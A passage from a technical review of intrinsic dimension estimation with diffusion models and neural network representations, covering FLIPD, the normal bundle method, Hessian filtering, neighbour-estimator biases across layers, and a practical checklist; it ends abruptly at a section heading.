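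The threshold $\tau$ is needed because an invertible map has no singular value of exactly zero. Without a threshold, the estimate would always be the ambient dimension. Kamkari and colleagues found that no single $\tau$ worked well on every dataset. To calibrate it, they estimated the average dimension of the training data with local principal components, then searched for the $\tau$ at which the model's average estimate for 80 training images matched that value. In one detection test, with a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, calibration raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.94. In another, it lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.95.

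Any error in the local principal components estimate carries over into the calibration. Kamkari and colleagues tested the procedure on 800-dimensional data with 50 to 200 true dimensions, and the calibrated thresholds recovered the right values. But they built those datasets by repeating coordinates, which makes the data flat, and principal components work best on flat data. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) reports an estimate of only 18 from local principal components on synthetic images with 100 true dimensions. A flow calibrated to that estimate might still rank images correctly, but its own estimates would be far too low.

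### The normal bundle method

Stanczuk and colleagues' own method uses a diffusion model and counts the directions that lead off the surface. For an image $x$ with $D$ coordinates, it works as follows:

1. Add a little Gaussian noise to $x$, separately $4D$ times, to get $4D$ nearby points.
2. Compute the score at each point and stack the resulting vectors into a matrix.
3. Sort the matrix's singular values from largest to smallest and find the biggest drop.
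4. Count the values before the drop and subtract that number from $D$.

For data on a line in the plane, nearly all the scores are perpendicular to the line, so the matrix has one large singular value and the estimated dimension is 2 − 1 = 1.

The method works because noise typically moves a point about $\sigma$ off the surface in each perpendicular direction, and the score pulls it back with a strength of about $\sigma/\sigma^2 = 1/\sigma$. The score's component along the surface depends on how unevenly the data are spread and does not grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. At $\sigma = 0.01$, the score is about 100 in each perpendicular direction, compared with perhaps 1 along the surface. Stanczuk and colleagues proved that, for points close enough to a smooth manifold, the score's direction converges to the direction toward the nearest point on the manifold as the noise goes to zero.

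In their tests, the method estimated dimensions of 11 and 51 for spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space. For a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, it estimated 1, while a linear method estimated 98. For two families of synthetic images whose true dimension is 100, it estimated 100 and 98, while the neighbour-based MLE gave between 34 and 40.

The method's weakness is its rule for finding the drop in singular values. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* that its estimates were often almost equal to the ambient dimension. This can happen when the first few singular values are far larger than the rest, because the biggest drop then comes right after them and the method counts only a handful of perpendicular directions. For a 5-dimensional Gaussian in 10 dimensions, the average error was 5.0. Setting the cut-off where the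 estimate stays level over a range of thresholds reduced the error to 0.005.

Other researchers have changed the rule too. *Losing dimensions* (2024) discards the first singular value and looks for a sharp bend in the curve of the remaining values, and reports that this is more robust when there is no clear drop. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 10, 10, 10 and 1 have a stable rank of 3.01. The stable rank needs no cut-off, but one oversized value still distorts it. For example, values of 100, 10, 10 and 10 have a stable rank of 1.03.

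### FLIPD

FLIPD, which Kamkari and colleagues introduced, gets the dimension from how quickly the noisy density falls as the noise grows. Around a point on a $d$-dimensional surface, noise of size $\sigma$ mixes in data from a patch whose size is proportional to $\sigma^d$, and spreads it over a volume proportional to $\sigma^D$. The density at the point therefore scales like $\sigma^{d-D}$, which gives

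$$d \approx D + \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \log \sigma}$$

An earlier method, LIDL, measured this slope by training a separate flow at each of several noise levels and fitting a line. A single diffusion model already covers all the noise levels. The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density spreads under noise, takes the form $\partial p_\sigma/\partial\sigma = \sigma\,\Delta p_\sigma$ for plain added noise, where $\Delta$ is the sum of the second derivatives. Multiplying by $\sigma/p_\sigma$ and rewriting the result in terms of the score gives the slope directly:

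$$\text{FLIPD}(x,\sigma) = D + \sigma^2\left(\operatorname{tr}\nabla s(x) + \lVert s(x)\rVert^2\right)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}\nabla s$, adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own axis. A few random directions are enough to approximate it, so FLIPD is fast. On a CIFAR-10 image, FLIPD took 0.13 seconds and the normal bundle method took 10.8. At the size Stable Diffusion works with, FLIPD took 0.2 seconds, while the normal bundle method needed 2.5 hours just to build its matrix. Many diffusion models scale down the image's values as they add noise, and for those the user must scale $x$ by the same factor before computing the score.

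Suppose the data lie along the horizontal axis of a plane, with a Gaussian spread of variance 1. After adding noise, the variance is $1+\sigma^2$ along the line and $\sigma^2$ across it, so the score at $(x_1, x_2)$ is

$$s = \left(-\frac{x_1}{1+\sigma^2},\; -\frac{x_2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

At the centre the score is zero, and only the trace matters:

$$\text{FLIPD} = 2 - \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right) = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

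With noise of 0.1 this is 0.99, close to the true dimension of 1, but with noise of 1 it is 0.5. The estimate also depends on position along the line. At $x_1 = 2$ the squared score adds $4\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)^2$, which raises the estimate to 1.03 with noise of 0.1 and to 1.5 with noise of 1. At large noise, the estimates at two points on the same line can differ by a factor of three.

### Choosing the noise scale and the network

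For a Gaussian in any number of dimensions, the same calculation at the centre gives a contribution of $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ from each direction in which the data have variance $v$. This is nearly 1 when the data vary much more than the noise in that direction, and nearly 0 when they vary much less. Kamkari and colleagues tested this with ten directions, three of variance 0.0001, three of variance 1 and four of variance 1,000. As the noise increased, the estimate levelled off first at 7 and then, at a noise level of about 6.2, at 4. The noise scale thus sets the resolution of the estimate, as k does for neighbour estimators.

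The noise level can be chosen automatically by computing FLIPD at 50 levels and finding the "knee", where the curve of estimates bends most sharply. On a curved mixture of 10-, 25- and 50-dimensional pieces in 100 dimensions, this reduced the average error from 14.4 at a fixed noise level to 3.9. FLIPD also ranked points correctly by dimension in every mixture tested, but it was not always the most accurate method. On a flat mixture in 800 dimensions, its average error was 14.3, while local principal components were almost exact.

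Knee-finding gave plausible results for simple images with a fully connected network, but not with a U-Net, the convolutional design that many image diffusion models use. Kamkari and colleagues had to set the noise level by hand for U-Nets, and they acknowledge that the estimates depend strongly on the architecture. The rankings were more reliable, since FLIPD with a U-Net still tended to place images with more detail and texture above plainer ones.

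Architecture also affects the estimates when the true dimension is known. In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) computed FLIPD on a 32-dimensional torus in 128 dimensions. At a noise level of 0.05, the average error was 3.3 with a transformer and 30.5 with a fully connected network. Reducing the noise to 0.01 raised the transformer's error to 20.2, although in theory less noise should reduce the error.

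Memorization may explain part of this. Yeats and colleagues trained on only 2,000 points and went through them about 2,500 times. For a model that fits its training points perfectly, Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, show that FLIPD reduces to a weighted average over the training points $X_i$:

$$\text{FLIPD}(x,\sigma) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\lVert X_i - x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

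The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and fall off rapidly with distance. If $x$ is itself a training point and the others are many noise widths away, nearly all the weight falls on $x$ and the estimate is 0. Estimates close to zero would produce an error of about 30 when the true dimension is 32. Estimates near zero are useful for finding memorized items but make it harder to measure the dimension of the data.

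### Impossible estimates

The weighted average cannot be negative, and neither can an estimate computed from the exact score of the true distribution. Negative FLIPD estimates therefore come from errors in the learned score or in the approximation of the trace. Small errors can produce them because the formula subtracts one large number from another. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values and a true dimension of 20, the trace term should be about −3,052. Overestimating its magnitude by 1% gives an estimate of −10.5. Negative estimates are more likely at low noise levels, since diffusion models fitted to low-dimensional data tend to have numerically unstable scores as the noise approaches zero.

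Estimates can also exceed the dimension of the whole space. In the plane example, for a point 1 unit above the line, the squared score adds $x_2^2/\sigma^2$, which is 100 at a noise level of 0.1, so FLIPD is about 101 in a two-dimensional space. Like the neighbour estimate above the sheet, this figure mostly measures distance from the data. A generative model can assign a low, plausible dimension to an unfamiliar input only if its learned density differs from the true one there, for example because the network treats smooth regions of any picture alike. How a particular network behaves far from its training data has to be tested.

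### Noisy data

Real images contain sensor noise and compression artefacts, so they lie near a surface instead of exactly on it. Yeats and colleagues describe this with a thickness $\eta$, the standard deviation of the data in directions perpendicular to the surface. Under their assumptions, the average FLIPD estimate on noisy inputs is at least

$$d + (D-d)\,\frac{\eta^2}{\sigma^2+\eta^2}$$

With 3,072 pixel values, 100 true dimensions and a thickness one tenth of the added noise, the second term is 29. It rises to 1,486 when the thickness equals the noise, and the total approaches 3,072 as the noise shrinks further. In practice, the noise therefore has to be well above the thickness of the data, even though in theory it should be as small as possible.

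The same bound holds for the denoising loss, a simpler estimator that Yeats and colleagues propose. It adds noise to a point, has the model predict the noise, and averages the squared error in units of $\sigma^2$. The model can recover the part of the noise that moved the point off the surface, but not the part that moved it along the surface. Each direction along the surface therefore adds about 1 to the squared error, so the total estimates the dimension. This requires no derivatives of the network. On their five test shapes, the dimension estimates had a lower average error than FLIPD's at every noise level and with both networks. For example, with the transformer at a noise level of 0.05, the average error was 3.2, compared with 4.3 for FLIPD.

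### Disagreement with neighbour estimators

Estimates for MNIST, the handwritten digits, differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Method | Estimated dimension of MNIST | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MLE, 3 to 20 neighbours | 7 to 13 | Pope and colleagues |
| MLE, 5 or 20 neighbours | 14 or 13 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Local principal components | 38 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| FLIPD, fully connected network | about 130 on average | Kamkari and colleagues |
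| Normal bundle, highest estimate for each digit | 66 (digit 1) to 152 (digit 9) | Stanczuk and colleagues |

Stanczuk and colleagues argue that the neighbour methods underestimate dimension. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a bottleneck of a few units and then reconstruct it, and found that reconstruction kept improving quickly until the bottleneck had roughly as many units as their own estimate of the dimension. This check tends to favour high estimates, because a bottleneck may need more units than the surface has dimensions. For example, a ring has dimension 1, but a single number can't encode it without a break.

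Underestimation by the MLE probably explains only part of the gap. On Stanczuk and colleagues' synthetic images, the MLE gave 14 to 16 when the true dimension was 20, and 34 to 40 when it was 100. If MNIST behaved like those images, an MLE of 14 would suggest a true dimension of about 20, not 150. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the two methods measure variation at different scales. A diffusion model at small noise is sensitive to slight variations in stroke edges and grey levels, whereas the distance between two different digits mostly reflects their overall shape.

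The estimated dimension also depends on the type of generator. *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing* (2023) compared a diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a short random code. The autoencoder's estimates for clean images were 13 ± 3, much lower and less varied than the diffusion model's. None of these figures can serve as a standard for the others, and a threshold chosen with one estimator can't be used with another.

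### Proofs of FLIPD and their limits

Kamkari and colleagues proved that FLIPD converges to the true dimension, but only for flat surfaces. Earlier theory established that $\log p_\sigma(x)$ equals $(d-D)\log\sigma$ plus a bounded remainder. This was not enough to prove convergence on curved surfaces, because FLIPD measures the slope of $\log p_\sigma(x)$ with respect to $\log\sigma$, and a bounded remainder can keep oscillating. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved that the slope of the remainder vanishes as the noise goes to zero. Their result covers smooth curved manifolds, and unions of manifolds of different dimensions as long as a gap separates them. It requires that the density be continuous and positive at the point and that the data not spread out too widely. The proof also assumes a perfectly learned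 score and a point exactly on the manifold, so it does not cover the off-manifold inputs that a novelty detector must handle.

Seo and colleagues worked out how fast the error shrinks on a smooth $d$-dimensional manifold. Even with a perfect score, FLIPD differs from $d$ by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, as in the plane example, where $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ is roughly $1-\sigma^2$. Estimating FLIPD from $n$ samples adds an average squared error of order

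$$\frac{1}{n\sigma^d}$$

Here $n\sigma^d$ is roughly the number of samples within a distance $\sigma$ of the point. This rate is minimax over a range of noise levels that are not too small, meaning that no method using only the samples can do better in the worst case. In 10 dimensions, halving the noise cuts the bias to a quarter but multiplies the squared sampling error by about 1,000. Diffusion models therefore still need nearby data, although the exponent is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of pixels. A network may do better than the worst case on data that suit its architecture, but it may also do worse, since the matching upper bound applies to the exact solution of the training problem and not to a network's approximation of it.

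### Counting flat directions with the Hessian

FLIPD's sensitivity to small errors comes from adding up thousands of perpendicular directions. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, counts the directions along the surface instead. The method, Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD), uses the Hessian of $-\log p_\sigma$, the matrix of its second derivatives, which equals minus the Jacobian of the score. At small noise, its eigenvalues stay moderate along the surface and are close to $1/\sigma^2$ across it. LHSD passes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ through a filter and adds up the results:

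$$\text{LHSD}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{1+(|\lambda_i|/\kappa)^p}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{c}{\sigma^2}$$

For the line in the plane at a noise level of 0.1, with $c = 0.1$ and $p = 4$, the eigenvalues are 0.99 and 100 and the cut-off $\kappa$ is 10. The filter turns the eigenvalues into 0.9999 and 0.0001, which add up to 1. A 1% error in the large eigenvalue barely changes this result, but it changes FLIPD by 0.01 for every perpendicular direction. The noise scale still has to be right, because at a noise level of 1 the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1, the cut-off is 0.1, and LHSD gives almost 0.

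Osada checks for this with the share of eigenvalues close to the cut-off, which should be near zero when the cut-off lies between the two clusters. The share is also near zero when the cut-off has moved past both clusters, so the user has to look at the whole curve across noise levels. LHSD avoids computing the full matrix by approximating the sum from random directions, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

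Osada compared the methods on nine synthetic datasets with 100 to 3,072 coordinates. The average error was 6.6 for LHSD, 307.4 for FLIPD and 1,319.9 for the normal bundle method. FLIPD was slightly more accurate than LHSD on three flat datasets. But on a curved mixture with 3,072 coordinates, its error was 1,241, compared with 5.2 for LHSD.

The settings used for the older methods probably widen the gap between their errors and LHSD's. On 900-dimensional data in 3,072 dimensions, the normal bundle method's error was 2,171, which corresponds to an estimate of 3,071. The biggest-drop rule gives that estimate when the drop comes right after the first singular value. On a curved mixture of 10, 25 and 50 dimensions in 100, Osada reports an error of 13.7 for FLIPD, close to the 14.4 that Kamkari and colleagues got at a fixed noise level and well above the 3.9 they got with knee-finding. LHSD's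 error of 2.2 is still lower than 3.9.

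## Checking what an estimate measures

Researchers can measure an estimator's error on a synthetic dataset because they know the dimension of the data. They don't have this information for a trained network's representations, so an estimate of 40 for some layer could be accurate, far too low, or a measurement of something else. Schulte and Rügamer argue that neighbour-based estimates do not track the true dimension of representations, even in relative terms. Their proof is correct but supports a narrower conclusion, that we cannot infer a rise in dimension from a rise in the estimate between one layer and the next. It leaves open whether the estimates can usefully compare inputs at the same layer.

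### Estimates fall short in high dimensions

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points at a time from uniform balls of increasing dimension and ran TwoNN and the MLE on them. Both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew quickly with the true dimension. Other values of k did not remove it. The ambient dimension hardly mattered, since a 50-dimensional ball got much the same estimate however many coordinates recorded it. Huang and colleagues give figures for four standard test shapes:

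| True dimension | MLE | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| 17 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| 24 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| 70 | 35.7 | 40.2 |

Estimates come out too low in high dimensions because there are too few points. With 5,000 points in a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically at a distance of about $5000^{-1/d}$, which is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.92 in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, a neighbourhood of the centre therefore extends almost to the edge of the data, and the neighbourhoods of most points extend past it. The number of points in a neighbourhood then grows more slowly than $r^d$ as the radius $r$ increases, which lowers the estimate. Collecting more data is not a practical solution, because it would take about $10^{100}$ points to bring the nearest neighbour within 0.1 of the centre.

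Researchers often respond by calling the estimate a lower bound and relying only on comparisons. The table gives some support for this, since the four shapes are in the right order, although the MLE shrinks the difference between 24 and 70 dimensions from 46 to 18.5. Comparisons work as long as the bias follows a consistent rule, such as the estimate rising with the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem shows that no such rule holds across the layers of a network.

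### Why true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that, for every pair of points,

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert \le L\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

The function can increase the distance between two points by at most a factor of $L$. Tripling a number is Lipschitz with $L = 3$. Taking the square root is not Lipschitz, because it sends 0 and 0.0001 to 0 and 0.01, which are a hundred times as far apart. This factor grows without limit as the second number gets closer to zero.

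Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalization layers are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. If one layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the next has a constant of 5, the two together stretch distances by a factor of at most 15.

Suppose the data around a point $x$ form a two-dimensional sheet, so the share of the data within a small distance $\rho$ of $x$ is $c\rho^2$. A layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ maps $x$ to $y$ and maps everything within $\rho$ of $x$ to within $L\rho$ of $y$. A ball of radius $r$ around $y$ must then contain at least the data that lay within $r/L$ of $x$, which is a share of $(c/L^2)\,r^2$. If the outputs filled a three-dimensional region around $y$, the share would be proportional to $r^3$, which is less than $(c/L^2)\,r^2$ for small enough $r$. The outputs around $y$ therefore have a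 dimension of at most 2. This holds however large $L$ is, because $L$ affects only the coefficient of $r^2$ and not the exponent.

The same argument works for any starting dimension and for every layer, so the pointwise dimension can stay the same or fall from layer to layer, but never rise. For example, a layer can flatten a solid into a sheet, and it can bend, fold or stretch a sheet, but it cannot turn a sheet into a solid.

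Standard self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, which is enough in practice, though not over all possible inputs. Hard choices, such as passing a token only to the few subnetworks with the highest scores, are discontinuous. Schulte and Rügamer limit the theorem to regions where each layer is Lipschitz. These discontinuities probably matter little, because a hard choice cuts the data into finitely many pieces, and if the layer is Lipschitz on each piece, no piece gains a dimension.

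The theorem also covers data on several separate manifolds. Pointwise dimension depends only on the immediate surroundings of a point, so the proof applies to each manifold in turn. A similar proof gives the same result for the Hausdorff dimension.

Published estimates rise in the early layers of almost every network studied, and fall later. Mixing classes in one sample does not explain the rise. Schulte and Rügamer ran TwoNN on the representations of ImageNet images in ResNet-34, an image classifier, taking seven classes one at a time, and the estimate still rose for each class.

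### The dimension of text is zero

The true dimension of a language model's representations is zero. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts of finite length are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each layer turns each prompt into a definite set of vectors, so the possible representations are also countable, and a countable set of points has dimension 0.

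The definition of pointwise dimension gives the same answer. If a representation occurs with probability $c$, every ball around it, however small, contains at least that share of the data. The ratio $\log c/\log r$ then goes to zero as the radius $r$ shrinks, but it may get close to zero only at very small radii. For a prompt with a probability of $10^{-30}$ and no others nearby, the ratio is 10 at a radius of $10^{-3}$, 1 at $10^{-30}$ and 0.1 at $10^{-300}$. No estimator works at distances anywhere near that small.

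Schulte and Rügamer exempt images from the argument that the dimension is zero, on the grounds that light varies continuously and pixel values are rounded only for recording, whereas words are discrete by nature. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on what we choose to idealize. The number of possible stored images is also finite, so the argument would apply to them if we took the files literally. We could equally idealize text by describing the cloud of representations at distances too large to distinguish individual prompts. The result of zero is still a useful reminder that the dimension of a language model's layer is meaningful only at a specified scale.

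### What makes the estimates rise

Changes in neighbour distances could explain why dimension estimates rise in early layers if the dimension itself does not. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and measured the neighbour distances at each layer. The distances grew through the network. In the early layers, the distances to the first and second neighbours grew by about as much as those to the 32nd and 64th, which brought the ratios between the distances closer to 1. MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all give higher estimates when those ratios shrink.

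A point with neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 has an MLE of 5.9. Adding 1 to each distance gives 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The logarithms of 2.3/2.0, 2.3/2.1 and 2.3/2.2 are 0.140, 0.091 and 0.044. Their average is 0.092, so the estimate rises to 10.9.

Schulte and Rügamer examined why the distances between neighbouring prompts grow with depth. The number of units is the same in every layer, so it cannot be the cause. The average cosine similarity between prompts, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction, barely changed with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors did get longer, and their length rose closely with the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that models spread prompts out by adding context to the last token.

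Growing length cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the estimate at 5.9. In their convolutional image networks, the vectors mostly got shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose early on. The effect depends on whether the added content differs between prompts. If a layer adds nearly unrelated content to each vector, spread over many directions, every squared distance grows by roughly the same amount. Adding 3 to each of the four squared distances moves the nearest neighbour from 1 to 2, just as doubling the vectors did, but raises the MLE to 18.6.

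The estimates also resemble a measure of linear spread. Let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction of a layer's representations. The von Neumann entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 1.39 when four directions share the variance equally, and 0.17 when one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each. Schulte and Rügamer found that entropy rose in early layers and fell in later ones, very much as GRIDE's estimates did. The two patterns were also similar in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Entropy can rise through a Lipschitz layer without contradiction, because a layer that amplifies weak directions evens out the variance. Schulte and Rügamer therefore propose interpreting the neighbour estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is spread.

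Two curves that rise and then fall over a few dozen layers will look alike even if they are only loosely related, so the match between entropy and intrinsic dimension is suggestive at most. The two quantities can differ. Points on a flat ring and points in a filled disc both vary equally in two directions, so both have an entropy of $\ln 2$, but a neighbour estimator can distinguish them. This form of entropy also gives only one value for a whole layer, so it cannot replace LID for flagging single items.

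### A limit at radius zero and estimates at a finite one

The theorem concerns balls whose radius shrinks to zero, but an estimator works at the distances between sampled points, so an estimate can rise even when the true dimension does not. For example, suppose a straight thread of length 1 is stretched and wound 100 times around a spool of radius 1 and height 1. This map is Lipschitz with a constant of about 628, and the thread remains one-dimensional. Adjacent turns are 0.01 apart. With 1,000 random points on the thread, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.04, so the nearest neighbours mostly lie on other turns. TwoNN gives about 1 before the winding and about 2 after it. The estimate would return to 1 only with a few hundred thousand points.

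An estimate of 2 is too high for the thread, but it describes the sample fairly, because the sample looks just like 1,000 points on the surface of the spool. Layers of real networks may similarly scatter prompts that differ as much as two typical Wikipedia passages do, even though they map nearly identical prompts to nearly identical vectors, as the theorem requires. A rise in the estimate would then reflect a real change in how the network arranges inputs that differ by that much.

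This also weakens the test that Schulte and Rügamer suggest for future estimators, that estimates should not increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They describe it as necessary but not sufficient, and an estimator that always gave 5 would pass. But an estimator that read the spool sample correctly would fail, because 1,000 points are too few to reveal the thread.

Later papers that cite the theorem accept it and interpret the estimates differently. Huang and colleagues measured four image classifiers and found the familiar rise and fall with three estimators. Their two calibrations disagreed by 100 dimensions or more at the peak, so they interpret the shape of the curve and its sensitivity to calibration rather than treat either set of numbers as the true dimension.

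### What a finite-scale estimate is good for

The theorem doesn't constrain comparisons between two kinds of input at one layer, because both have passed through the same layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares simple and complex versions of three constructions in six language models. One comparison is between sentences that add clauses at the end and sentences that nest one clause inside another, as in "the rat the cat chased fled". The more complex version consistently gave higher estimates, although the layers where the difference appeared varied by construction. Estimates can evidently carry information about the input whether or not they equal an actual dimension.

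In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the LID of single text excerpts from 46 features of the text, such as its length and its share of nouns. They estimated LID in Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B, comparing each excerpt with the same reference set of 15,000 others. The features accounted for 44% to 55% of the variation in LID in the middle layers and about 25% in the early layers, where length mattered most. LID tended to be low for technical prose with many common nouns and long words, and high for informal or narrative text with many pronouns and verbs.

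A detector that flags low LID would therefore raise many false alarms on technical writing, much as an image detector would on plain pictures. Domenichelli and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Leaving out word frequency made almost no difference, and leaving out length and other surface features lowered performance by 2 to 3 percentage points in the middle layers. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, predicted almost nothing when used alone. That last test is less conclusive than it appears, because the rank correlation between perplexity and LID was 0.49 in Qwen's middle layer, and a flexible method such as the random forest they used can easily overfit a single noisy variable. A text's predictability probably explains part of its LID.

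They used k = 1,000, the closest 7% of the reference set, because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates, but they warn that a stable estimate need not be a local one. They also found similar LID distributions for excerpts from the training and test portions of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. So being in the training data does not visibly shift LID, though this is weak evidence about the small minority of passages that a model can recite.

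An estimate can also be useful when its assumptions fail, but it may not equal the true dimension. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has dimension 1. TwoNN's estimate went to infinity because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the logarithm of the ratio of their distances, which TwoNN divides by, is zero. The MLE also failed to settle at 1. For neighbours at distances 1, 1, 2 and 2, it gives 2.2. Both formulas assume random, independent points, but some training methods deliberately spread representations evenly.

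An estimator based on the length of the minimum spanning tree gave the correct dimension for the helix. Mordacq and colleagues applied it to 33 image models trained without labels and compared the estimates with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each model's representations. The rank correlation was about −0.8, so models with lower estimates usually had higher accuracy. The estimate can therefore be used to rank models with little computation. The correlation does not establish that the estimates are true dimensions, and the theorem applies to spanning trees as much as to neighbour distances.

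### Vocabulary can reverse a comparison

Comparing inputs at one layer is safe only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Nouns and prepositions swapped order once Osman and colleagues matched their vocabularies, and a simple formula predicts where such reversals can occur. In a set of N passages, k equals the number of passages per word when the number of distinct final words is

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

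With 10,000 passages, the estimate starts to shift from variation within words to variation between them at a vocabulary of 625 words for k = 16, 78 words for k = 128, and about 20 words for k = 512. The noun and preposition comparison used k = 128. Its original vocabularies lay on opposite sides of the 78-word boundary, and the matched ones both lay below it.

Vocabulary size has opposite effects on the estimate below and above the boundary. Below it (the local regime), sets with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues suggest that having more passages per noun lets the estimator capture more of that noun's variation. This is consistent with the high-dimension bias, which shrinks as points become denser. Above the boundary (the global regime), estimates rose with the number of nouns, but the effect levelled off. At k = 512, sets with 2,500 and 5,000 nouns had almost the same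 estimates.

Sets right at the boundary had a second, sharper peak in the last layers. Osman and colleagues attribute this peak to clusters loosening there, which moves the estimate from one regime into the other, rather than to a new stage of processing. The usual peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so vocabulary does not explain it. The boundary was where they predicted in all eight models they tested, with the MLE as well as GRIDE, and with a mixture of word classes. All the text came from English Wikipedia.

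Inputs can cluster by their final words, but shared templates, shared topics and near-copies should also make them cluster. This is a particular concern in a search for memorized items, where duplicates tend to be numerous.

### Rewriting a network without changing what it does

An engineer can rotate all the hidden vectors at one layer of a network and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights without changing any output. If a measurement of those vectors changes under the rotation, it depends on the coordinates used to represent them.

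Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested parallel analysis, which counts the principal components whose variance exceeds the level expected by chance. The method estimates that level by shuffling each unit's values separately. If the data lie on a line along the first axis of a plane, shuffling the first coordinate leaves the variance along the line unchanged, so nothing exceeds chance and the count is 0. If the line is rotated by 45 degrees, shuffling the two coordinates separately removes the correlation between them. The variance along the line is then about twice the level expected by chance, so the count is 1.

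Karasan applied rotations of this kind to five small language models processing passages retrieved to answer a question. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages, though usually by about 2 components out of 39. The system also used the count to judge whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, and a median of 26% of those judgments flipped. Repeating the shuffles with a different random seed flipped none of 1,200 judgments. In a version that only centred the data, the variances along the principal components were identical before and after rotation, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed.

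These results concern a component count, not neighbour estimators. Rotation preserves distances, so it does not change MLE, TwoNN or GRIDE estimates, but other changes that preserve the network's output can. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 does not affect the network's output. If the unit's activation varied by 0.001 before this rescaling and another unit's varied by 1, the pair would look like a line at ordinary sample sizes. After the rescaling, it would look like a square. The estimate would rise from 1 to 2, although the true dimension was 2 throughout. Standardizing every unit to the same variance would fix this, but the estimate would then depend on rotation.

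### A checklist

1. Match the samples. Use the same number of inputs in each group, with similar lengths and the same number of distinct final words, and remove near-copies. For language models, compute N/k and check what share of each point's neighbours end in the same word.
2. Repeat the estimate at several scales, for example k from 16 to 512. If the order of two groups changes along the way, report the change as the finding.
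3. Run the estimator on synthetic balls of known dimension with the same number of points as the real sample. If 24 and 70 dimensions come out as 17 and 36, a difference of 5 between real groups may stand for much more. Then append a few independent random coordinates to the real vectors, with about the same spread as the data, and see whether the estimate rises by that number. *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* proposes tests of this type, in which the transformation shifts LID by a known amount.
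4. Shuffle the group labels and recompute the difference many times. A real difference should be larger than almost all the shuffled ones.
5. Draw random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the layer's representations, and estimate their dimension too. If the Gaussian points give the same curve across layers, the neighbour estimate adds nothing to what linear spread already explains.
6. Plot vector length, neighbour distances and entropy next to the estimate. Keep the number of inputs fixed, because entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of that number, and Chun and colleagues found that all existing measures of global dimension depend on sample size.
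7. State whether the vectors were raw, centred or standardized, and repeat the estimate with another choice. For a count based on shuffled units, also repeat it after a random rotation.

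## Reading generalization and overfitting from dimension during training

Engineers can also use dimension estimates to compare a whole network with other networks or with itself earlier in training. These estimates need no labels, whereas engineers normally detect overfitting by testing a model on validation data, labelled examples kept out of training, which can be scarce. Low dimension is linked to good generalization and rising dimension to wrong labels, but both links have exceptions. Few studies have tested whether dimension predicts anything that a simpler rule would miss.

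### Fourteen image classifiers

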